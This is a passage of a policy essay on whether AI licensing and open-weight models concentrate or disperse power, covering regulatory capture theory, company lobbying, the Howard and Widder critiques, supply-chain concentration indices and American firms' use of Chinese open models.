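The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that companies often want regulation because a government can keep their competitors out of a market, which they usually can't do themselves. A few firms gain a lot from a rule that limits competition, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses only a little and has no strong reason to fight back.

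Capture can also happen gradually, after legislators have passed a rule with good intentions. A regulator needs experts, and most of them work in the industry or hope to. Anderljung and colleagues raised this problem themselves and suggested hiring independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making former regulators wait before working for companies they used to regulate.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how rules that serve private interests win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some southern US states. Baptists publicly argued for the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. The two groups did not need to cooperate.

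Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's idea to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published in June. He told Ben Thompson in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). The Baptists of AI are people who sincerely believe that it threatens society. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises the bootleggers as those who take advantage of the hysteria. Andreessen meant chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a handful of AI vendors and protected them from start-ups and open-source projects. He compared the likely result to American banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers set out to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and the largest banks ended up larger.

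On this account, licensing would create a cartel that held the power, and start-ups would suffer first. Andreessen's remedy is to let large companies, start-ups and open-source projects compete, with government protection for none of them. He doesn't fit the concentration-first view completely, though, because he names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk in the essay. That is partly a fear of concentrated power, but he also uses it to argue that American companies should move as fast as they can.

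Andreessen cannot use the theory to show that the Baptists are wrong. Strict airline safety rules may well protect established airlines from competitors, but they also prevent crashes. He therefore needs a separate argument that the dangers are imaginary, and he argues that AI is software with no wishes of its own, which people own and control. This addresses the fear that machines will rebel, but not the fear that someone will use AI to make a weapon. It also leaves open which people will own and control AI.

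### A $5 million rule

A rule can help a company that has to obey it by burdening smaller competitors more. Suppose every AI developer, whatever its size, must spend $5 million a year on audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 25 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $20 million, but 0.025 percent for a firm with sales of $20 billion.

Suppose also that each firm keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit before the rule takes effect. The small firm's $4 million profit becomes a $1 million loss, and it eventually closes. The large firm's profit falls only from $4 billion to $3.995 billion.

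Whether the large firm profits as a bootlegger depends on how many small rivals the rule forces to close. If it takes over all the customers of one such rival and earns the same margin on them, it gains $4 million but has spent $5 million, for a net loss of $1 million. If two rivals close, it comes out $3 million ahead, and if fifty close, $195 million ahead.

Now suppose that legislators exempt every firm with revenue below $100 million. Some state laws have since used size thresholds, though with different figures.

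| Revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit if every firm pays | Profit with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $4 million | Loss of $1 million | $4 million |
| $99 million | $19.8 million | $14.8 million | $19.8 million |
| $101 million | $20.2 million | $15.2 million | $15.2 million |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $3.995 billion | $3.995 billion |

The exemption keeps the small firm in business. It also removes most of the large firm's motive, because the large firm now spends $5 million without forcing any small rival to close. Growing firms still face a problem, because a company that crosses the $100 million line earns less than it did just below the line until its revenue reaches $125 million. Some companies would stay small or sell themselves to a larger one. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties, so the simplest version of the capture argument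 fails if the exemption is well designed.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence that would depend on a model's capabilities, not its maker's revenue, so a start-up with no sales would need one if its model might be dangerous. But the cost of training the model would probably be a bigger barrier to that start-up than the cost of compliance. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million, according to Howard's essay against licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). A $5 million compliance bill would add 5 percent to that, which any firm able to train a frontier model could afford.

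Delay would matter more. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that DeepMind needed about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 to develop a better model. A newcomer that waited six months for a licence could lose almost as much time as DeepMind needed, while established companies kept selling models the agency had already approved. The agency could also refuse the licence or demand changes that suited the way large companies work. An exemption for small firms would not help those that wanted to build frontier models, which are the ones most likely to threaten the leaders.

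Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about officials who control entry to a market than as a complaint about fixed costs. How much that warning should worry us depends on how the agency uses its discretion and whether large companies want such an agency.

### What the large companies lobbied for

Some AI companies wanted licensing in 2023. Microsoft endorsed it soon after Altman's testimony and proposed that the most powerful models should run in licensed data centres. Microsoft already owned one of the world's largest networks of data centres, so it could expect to benefit. This is close to what Andreessen's theory predicts.

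Other large companies disagreed. IBM opposed licensing, and Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with a technical agency to advise them. If licensing had clearly favored incumbents, more of them should have asked for it. IBM was not a leader in frontier models and may have feared that licensing would shut it out, but Google was a leader, so that explanation does not apply to it.

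OpenAI's lobbying was less consistent than Altman's testimony suggested. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and so should not automatically fall under the act's strictest duties. In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous.

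OpenAI's requests in 2023 were compatible. A company can gain both from a barrier to future competitors and from light duties on its current products, and Altman's proposal exempted the models of 2023. His change of position by 2025 fits Andreessen's theory less well, because OpenAI had become much larger by then and a barrier to entry should have been more valuable to it. Perhaps OpenAI expected licensing to burden its own releases but not those of foreign competitors. Altman may also have sincerely supported licensing in 2023 and later changed his mind, or adapted to a government that disliked regulation.

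Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, and thirteen described direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that this influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. If companies brought about an absence of rules, that would be a form of capture, though few people would call it a cartel. The study collected expert opinion, so it is better evidence of how capture might work than of how often it happens.

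Company executives also had privileged access to lawmakers. Witnesses at the Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They helped define which dangers mattered and which remedies were realistic, and they sometimes presented stricter alternatives as unworkable or even un-American. Sarah Myers West, then AI Now's managing director, thought the friendly tone of Altman's hearing showed how well private events, including his dinner with lawmakers, had worked. AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI* quotes her criticism of executives who encourage the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* puts the top technology companies' spending on congressional lobbying at nearly $70 million in the year before the hearing. That total covers every subject they lobbied on,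 so it is weak evidence about licensing.

The lobbying evidence supports the libertarian camp's argument in the case of Microsoft and, plausibly, OpenAI in 2023. Overall, though, it supports the AI-ethics camp's view that large companies use their influence to avoid restrictions. Big companies briefly asked for a licensing system, but lobbied for lighter duties before and after.

### The investors' own interest and the Biden meetings

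Yandle's analysis applies equally well to a coalition against regulation. By Andreessen's own logic, its Baptists are the many open-source developers who sincerely believe that people should be free to share software, and its bootleggers are the investors in AI start-ups, who make money if their companies can build and sell models without asking permission.

Andreessen's firm backed start-ups that built their own models, but it had also bought shares in OpenAI, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, the largest American company then releasing its model weights for free. A restriction on open weights would have hurt Meta and helped OpenAI. The firm stood to gain something either way, though most of its business depends on newcomers being able to compete. Andreessen asks readers to discount what AI executives say about regulation because they have money at stake. He does too, so the same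 discount should apply to him, though this does not make his argument wrong.

In December 2024 Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss a more direct reason to fear a cartel. He said that in meetings that spring, Biden administration officials had told him and his partner Ben Horowitz not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, the government expected two or three large companies to develop AI under its close control, and would protect them from competition in return. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, he said, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. Andreessen said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

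If this is accurate, it is better evidence for the libertarian view than anything in the lobbying record, because officials would have been planning the cartel themselves. But it is one participant's recollection of a private conversation, and he described it after publicly taking sides in an election. An official who said that only two or three companies would matter may have been predicting the effect of rising costs, as many investors were, rather than describing a plan.

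The administration's published policy differed from the plan Andreessen described. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not require a licence. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. Officials may say things in private that differ from published policy, so this does not disprove Andreessen's account, but it makes it unlikely that the whole administration had settled on that plan. The US government did try to punish a particular AI developer in 2026, under Trump.

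### The AI-ethics response in 2023

The AI-ethics camp had begun criticising the politics of AI safety two months before Altman's testimony. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed it. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an influential paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the biases and environmental harms of large language models.

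The four researchers objected on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They listed exploited workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people", as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They accepted some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed these. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

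The statement lists concentrated power last and criticizes it for worsening social inequality, so it does not rank concentration above every other danger. It describes this power as held by a few privileged individuals who decide what to build and expect everybody else to adapt. The AI Now Institute's 2023 report more clearly put concentration first.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said the pause letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied that the letter was an attempt to hold OpenAI back. Mitchell's accusation resembles the theory of Baptists and bootleggers that Andreessen published two months later, in which sincere people warn of a catastrophe and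 somebody with a commercial interest backs them.

When licensing was proposed in May, the camp's main complaint was that it would be too weak. West told The Verge that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which a licensed company carries on as before and faces no real liability when its systems cause harm. She noted that Altman's proposal postponed accountability, since it applied to systems nobody had built. The hearing barely mentioned facial recognition, although its errors had already led to wrongful arrests in the United States. In AI Now Institute's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing*, West called for limits on AI in policing and the use of biometric data.

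Libertarians and founders of AI companies worried more about competition. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code, and said it would concentrate power further. Mostaque said regulation always favours incumbents, although he had signed the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who testified alongside Altman, combined the two camps' complaints when he warned the senators that a rule might do nothing except "keep out the little players".

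Mitchell, who by then worked for Delangue at Hugging Face, was more open to licensing. She suggested requiring a licence for individual developers who train large commercial models, as some professions do for their members. This would have put the legal duty on a person, who could refuse an employer's instructions by citing the licence. It would also have let a qualified developer leave a large company and start a small one.

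In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published a framework called *Zero Trust AI Governance*. It describes AI's direction as the product of an arms race among a few unaccountable companies. The groups wanted regulators to enforce existing law first and then adopt clear prohibitions that are easy to administer. Their last principle, as EPIC summarises it, was that companies should have to prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

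That principle resembles licensing but is stricter in one respect, because it covers ordinary systems as well as future frontier models. If a company has to prove that a system is harmless before releasing it, some official must decide whether the proof is good enough. Libertarians would expect large companies to be better at producing this proof. The AI-ethics camp was willing to give the state this power because it thought the companies already had more power than the state did. It objected to Altman's plan largely because it thought the companies would write the rules.

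### Howard's argument about access

Jeremy Howard stands between the camps. He co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches AI programming and publishes free software. At the end of May 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Lazar and Narayanan are both sympathetic to the AI-ethics camp's concerns. In his July essay against licensing, Howard quotes the left-wing writer Naomi Klein and supports European rules for high-risk uses of AI, which Andreessen would be unlikely to do.

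He argues that people can use a general-purpose model to do harm, just as they can a pen or a computer, and that its maker cannot guarantee they won't. If regulators require models to be safe, a company can therefore comply only by never releasing the model itself to the public. People would have to use a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the company kept the weights.

People who have a model's weights can retrain it for new purposes, study and change its internal workings, and use it without the restrictions placed on customers. They can also use it to help build the next model, which increases their lead. If AI becomes extremely powerful, a small group inside a few companies will have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. The board that grants the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

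Howard expects criminals and foreign governments to steal models or bribe employees for them, and ambitious people to seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control them. He also expects enforcement to require governments to monitor what people do with ordinary computers, because volunteers could connect their home machines to train a model together.

Andreessen fears that the cost and delay of licensing will shut out competitors, which a government could address, at least in principle, with subsidies and quick decisions. Howard's objection would remain even if every licence were free and the officials were honest, because it concerns the gap between people who have a powerful model and people who are only allowed to send it questions. It would apply to a government laboratory as much as to a private cartel.

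Howard also argues that licensing would be most dangerous if the forecasts behind it turned out to be right. If progress stalls, licensing will have been unnecessary and some companies will have captured a fairly valuable market, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have placed it in very few hands. This is his best point, although open release would also be most dangerous in that case, since everyone would have the technology, including people who want to kill as many others as they can.

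He answers that defenders outnumber attackers. With open models, experts in security and biology everywhere could look for threats and prepare for them. Governments could regulate what people do with AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the laboratories and machines that an attacker would need. This argument is reasonable where defenders can act in time, as they often can when somebody finds a flaw in software. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, because one successful attack could kill millions before anyone developed and distributed a vaccine.

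Howard thinks weights are so easy to copy that nobody can control their spread, but he also expects a small group to keep exclusive access to them, and these two views are in tension. If copies leak as readily as he says, the group will not stay small. He partly deals with this by saying that criminals and governments will get the leaked models while law-abiding people do without. That is a serious problem, but a different one from a cartel with power that nobody else can match.

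The gap in access also existed without any licence. Howard notes that no major commercial model had public weights in July 2023, and no law had required the companies to keep them secret. A licence would have made it harder for anyone else to publish an equally good model, but the companies' advantage already came from money, computers and a commercial decision to sell access. Howard also thought society had plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. AI has since progressed much faster than that forecast implied, so both the concentration of power he feared and the misuse that licensing was meant to prevent are more pressing.

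### The licensing authors' reply

Howard wrote that *Frontier AI Regulation* failed to address the "huge, gaping problem" of unequal access, adding in a footnote that he had not seen anyone else address it either. His essay began as a critical review of a prepublication version that its authors sent him. They thanked him for his feedback, and he thanked three of them for their help.

On page 31 of the published paper, Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI, and that regulators could adopt the industry's point of view. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the lead authors, who then worked at OpenAI, later replied to Howard's supporters that this page acknowledged each of Howard's major points. He added that several of the authors had written about concentrated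 power before, and that it had long been a central worry in their field.

O'Keefe is right that the paper acknowledged the problem of centralisation, but it did not do much to solve it. Its remedies were a power to prevent abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to AI systems with low risks and high benefits. Howard's worry is unequal access to the most powerful models, which access to low-risk systems would not fix. O'Keefe later agreed that it was reasonable to think the paper should have said more about centralisation. He also thought Howard's essay had been good for the debate but overstated its case, for example by claiming that licensing could work only with global surveillance and the bombing of data centres.

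The two sides disagree most about what kind of technology AI is. In his opening statement at the Senate hearing in May, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). In an online discussion, O'Keefe and his co-authors similarly asked Howard whether he would still want to publish a model's weights if the model turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the right to vote. By O'Keefe's account, Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb.

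That prediction about AI doesn't settle how dangerous a model would have to be to justify restrictions. Someone who ranks concentration of power as the first concern should be able to answer that, even if they think no such model will exist. The licensing paper is more open about what would change its recommendation. It says that if millions of people became able to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to defend against dangerous uses, which is roughly the policy Howard already favoured.

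Howard and the supporters of licensing both assumed that publishing a model's weights gives real power to the people who download them, though he welcomed this and they feared it. In August 2023, researchers from the AI-ethics camp argued that open AI does much less to redistribute power than either side assumed.

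## The argument that open AI leaves power where it was

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, Whittaker and West argued that a company can publish a model's weights without giving up much of its power. Widder was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, Whittaker worked at the Signal Foundation and West at the AI Now Institute. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024 with the same conclusion.

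Widder and colleagues became suspicious of the praise for openness because, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, many of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI came from the large companies that open AI was supposed to challenge. Widder and colleagues take no position on whether openness is good in general, and they accept that it helps researchers and auditors. They deny only that it can spread power on its own, so an example of a useful open model does not refute them.

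### Five things a developer needs

Openness can let outsiders inspect a system (transparency), use it themselves, both legally and in practice (reusability), and adapt it or build on it (extensibility). Widder and colleagues looked for these three benefits in five resources that go into a large AI model.

| Resource | Transparency | Reuse | Extensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Partial. Outsiders can test a model but not read its behaviour off the numbers | Yes, for anyone who can pay to run it | Yes |
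| Data | Good, if the developer publishes it | Yes, after a lot of cleaning | Yes |
| Labour | Almost none | No | No |
| Development tools | Full | Full | Full, though large companies steer the main projects |
| Compute | Little | Only by buying or renting it | No |

People benefit most from published weights, because they can run the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data) without paying for the expensive initial training. But they inherit the original developer's choices about what the model learned, and they still have to pay to run it. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca, a model small enough to run on a laptop, but took their public chatbot offline because it cost too much and gave false answers.

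Some training data is also free, but developers still have to select and clean it. Common Crawl is a huge archive of web pages, and the non-profit EleutherAI built a collection called the Pile out of 22 smaller ones. The team behind BLOOM, an open model, combined 498 datasets and removed spam and other junk partly by hand. Publishing training data lets outsiders check whose work went into a model, but it can also help powerful groups at the expense of weaker ones. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, puts conditions on the use of its language data because it expects that richer outsiders would otherwise benefit more than its own community.

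Debates about openness rarely mention labour. Before a chatbot goes on sale, workers spend thousands of hours rating its answers and labelling violent or abusive text so that it learns what to avoid. OpenAI hired people in Kenya for this through a contractor, for low pay and with little support. Companies publish very little about such work, and critics rarely call them "closed" for it. Anyone who downloads the finished model benefits from this labour, but a newcomer building a different model has to pay workers to do it again.

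Development tools, by contrast, are almost completely open, yet large companies still have influence over them. Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, which began at Meta. In 2023 three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth used to. Google's equivalent, TensorFlow, works especially well with the chips that Google rents out through its cloud. The example of development tools is the weakest part of the argument, because OpenAI built its GPT models with PyTorch and Meta gained no say over them. Setting a standard is useful to a company, but it is a mild form of power if rivals can use the standard freely.

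The argument is strongest on compute. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release, and by August researchers at Brown University had rebuilt it and published their version. Training a model of that size cost about $40,000 in cloud computing. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million, 2,500 times as much, so a few academics could no longer do the same. Running a popular model is also expensive. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that serving ChatGPT's users took more compute every week than training GPT-4 had. They found one exception in Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer where BLOOM was trained, but even BLOOM then ran on Amazon's cloud.

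### How a company gains by giving a model away

A company that sells one part of a product benefits when the other parts get cheaper. Suppose customers will pay up to $100 a month for an AI service, which needs a model and a cloud company to run it. If the model's maker charges $60, the cloud company can charge no more than $40. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100, as long as customers have no alternative. If several cloud companies compete, and running the model costs each of them $20, the price falls towards $20 and customers keep most of the saving. Whether the free model enriches a cloud company or its customers therefore depends on competition among cloud companies, which releasing the model has not changed.

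Technology companies learned this from ordinary software. In 1999 IBM put $1 billion into Linux, a free operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android as open-source software in 2007, and developers wrote apps that made Google's phone platform more attractive. The European Commission later fined Google $4.3 billion for using Android to restrict competition. In 2019 Amazon made its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and sold it as a cloud service. MongoDB's chief executive had already complained that cloud companies were taking all the value and giving nothing back.

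Meta's release of LLaMA fits this history. After the model leaked, outside developers improved it for free, and Meta could put their improvements into its own products. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Mark Zuckerberg had similarly told investors that PyTorch made it easier for Meta to use other people's work.

These cases had different outcomes. Linux weakened a dominant company, as libertarians hope open AI will. MongoDB opened its product and lost business to Amazon, a larger company. Openness seems to favour whoever owns the scarce thing that people need alongside the free one. That is often a large company, but not necessarily the one that made the release.

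Widder and colleagues also describe how exemptions for open-source AI could be a form of regulatory capture. Google and the head of Microsoft's GitHub both told European officials that the AI Act's duties would hurt open development. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat objected that an exemption would shift those duties from the large company that built a model to the small one that fine-tuned it for sale. Andreessen makes the reverse argument about licensing, where he says the rule itself burdens small companies.

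### What a downloaded copy protects

Widder and colleagues call most products based on open models "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they depend on large companies for both the original model and the computers. The best libertarian reply is that this sets the standard for independence too high, since few customers want to build a frontier model from scratch, while most want to be able to refuse a bad deal.

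A company that sells access to a model can raise the price, change how the model behaves, close a customer's account or retire the model. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Those copies therefore limit the developer's power without relying on courts, regulators or the developer's cooperation.

Open models also limit what closed providers can charge. If anyone can run a good open model for $2 per million words, a provider with an equally good closed model can't charge much more than $2. A provider with a better model can charge extra only up to what the improvement is worth to customers. This limit holds even if few customers switch, because providers know they could. Customers can also move an open model from one cloud to another, which puts some pressure on cloud prices.

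The evidence suggests that this limit is real but loose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 finding by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. It also puts the cost of deploying open models at about a sixth of the cost of deploying closed ones. If the usage and revenue shares are right, closed providers earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open ones. Customers evidently thought the closed models were better or more convenient, or that switching wasn't worth the trouble.

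Leaving also requires a computer that can run the model. Half of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). A model of that size takes up less than a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, a popular open model from China, has a trillion parameters and needs at least half a terabyte of memory even after heavy compression. Most companies would have to rent hardware to run it, so the libertarian reply is stronger for small models than for those closest to the frontier.

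### Concentration layer by layer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. If ten model makers each have 10 percent of the market, their index is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If they all rent computers from three clouds with shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the index for clouds is 1,600 + 1,225 + 625, or 3,450. If one model maker then publishes its weights, ten newcomers adapt them, and eventually twenty companies have 5 percent each, the index for models falls to 500. The index for clouds stays at 3,450 because the twenty companies rent from the same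 three clouds in the same proportions.

The release could still affect the clouds indirectly. Suppose cheap models raise total spending on cloud services by a fifth. The index rises to about 3,785 if all the new business goes to the largest cloud, and falls to about 2,674 if it all goes to a fourth cloud. Widder and colleagues would expect the largest cloud to win the business, because a large cloud already has lower costs and more customers. Libertarians would expect the newcomer to win it, provided that regulators and utilities let it build.

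The real cloud market is less concentrated than this invented one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper about chokepoints in the supply chain, applies the same index to each layer:

| Layer | Who leads | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Largest firm has 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Three firms have 63% | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Largest of three firms has about 57% | 4,174 |
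| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML has 100% | About 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China has 99% | 9,804 |

One company also supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, which alone puts the index for that layer above 7,300.

Akimitsu's figures support Widder and colleagues' main point, since models are the least concentrated layer and opening them doesn't make the other layers less concentrated. But the figures are a poor match for the companies the AI-ethics camp blames. TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, and neither is what people usually mean by Big Tech. Cloud services, which get most of the AI Now Institute's attention, fall below the threshold for high concentration. The index may understate their concentration, because it covers cloud services of every kind and uses revenue as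 a stand-in for computing capacity. It also measures each layer separately, so it doesn't capture the advantage of a company like Google that has its own models, chips, cloud and customers.

Whoever controls a minor ingredient has power mainly because they can withhold it. Akimitsu shows that when an input's price rises, the cost of the final product rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only 0.1 percent to that cost. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all, and China banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Antitrust authorities have no power over a foreign government's refineries, so governments fight over these layers of the supply chain with export controls and subsidies. Libertarians are right to worry about states here, but open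 weights don't fix a shortage of chips.

### What people download

Longpre and colleagues made the most thorough study of who supplies open models. They obtained the full download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models, from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons they counted only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old ones that hardly anyone uses.

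Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Then Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and thousands of people began making their own versions, often to imitate a particular artistic style. By 2025, the three companies' share had become marginal. The share held by companies of all kinds fell from about 70 percent to 37 percent, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent.

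Some of the most popular suppliers only repackage models that companies make. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models to run on cheaper machines had more than 22 percent of downloads in the final year. But even when Longpre and colleagues credited every adapted model to the developer of the original, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 percent to more than half. This is the best evidence for the libertarian view of open models, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that openness mainly entrenches the largest companies.

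Other findings better support the AI-ethics camp. The share of downloads going to models with published training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. More developers also required users to accept conditions before downloading. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, together took 14 percent of downloads. In the final year, China's share was 17.1 percent and America's was 15.8 percent, and most of the rest went to individuals and international online groups.

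Downloads are a poor measure of use, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A student who tries a model once counts as much as a company that downloads it once and then serves millions of customers. Several of the researchers also work for Hugging Face, which gave them unusually good data and an interest in showing that its community matters. Power could also concentrate in Hugging Face itself, because most people look for models there, even though anyone can copy them to another site.

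### Chinese models inside American companies

Akimitsu reports that by July 2026 Chinese open models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but rejected it, because its users are unrepresentative and it attracts people who want models they can't easily get elsewhere. The figure probably exaggerates China's share of all AI use, but it is much higher than the fifth of usage that Nagle and Yue attributed to open models from all countries in 2025.

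The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months asking why American companies use Chinese AI models. They found that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The select committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release for their report, asks whether American businesses have to choose between those models and expensive or proprietary American ones. Its title suggests that the committees were arguing against Chinese models, so the companies' own evidence is more useful than the chairmen's conclusions.

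IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models, run on servers in the United States, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had not paid any of them. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

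The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models with the Chinese company Huawei's equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove from American phone networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports their warning that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's answers suggest that most companies could switch much faster. The comparison fits products like Composer 2 better, because their customers may not know which model they depend on.

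Neither camp's theory predicted very well that Meta would lose its lead among open models to Chinese competitors, some of them start-ups. Widder and colleagues expected openness to strengthen the companies that already dominated, and their main example was Meta. Their theory fits events better if it is about methods rather than particular companies. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it can profit from a free model in much the way Widder and colleagues describe. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers have also begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, now that many businesses rely on their models.

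Libertarians were right that downloadable models would give customers a cheap alternative and let start-ups like Anysphere build on other people's work. But they usually see open weights as a defence against governments, and they were less prepared for a government that funds open models because it expects to gain power. The committees report that China's State Council ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that developers who are losing money get state investment and subsidised compute. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have written about combining cheap exports with lasting dependence.

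The committees also found a danger that people who put preventing concentration first have to address. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that attack through flaws in software, without human help. The developer reported that it did this about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. People can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. Anyone who would reject the five-company law to prevent a concentration of power should say whether they accept this danger.

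### Whether new suppliers mean dispersed power

Power has dispersed in one important sense for models that American companies have already downloaded. Alibaba can't raise Airbnb's costs, read its messages or switch off its assistant, but it keeps some influence over what the model says. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* treats the ability to build values into a model as a form of power, and mentions that DeepSeek's model would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A company can retrain a model to remove a bias it knows about, but unnoticed biases are harder to remove, and few developers now publish the data that would help people find them.

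A supplier cannot take back a model that a company has already copied, but it can withhold later ones, and the company's competitors will soon have something better. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, foreign users would keep the models they already had, but those copies would protect them less with each new generation.

The number of suppliers matters less here than who can give them orders. DoorDash tried models from at least six competing Chinese developers, but one government has authority over all of them. Akimitsu finds the same difference in the wider market. The concentration index for producers of frontier models is only about 500 when counted by company. Counted by country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the latest figure covers only 23 models from part of the year. American customers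 now gain bargaining power from being able to choose between Chinese and American developers, but they could lose it if Beijing stopped the releases or Washington banned the models. The House chairmen already want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

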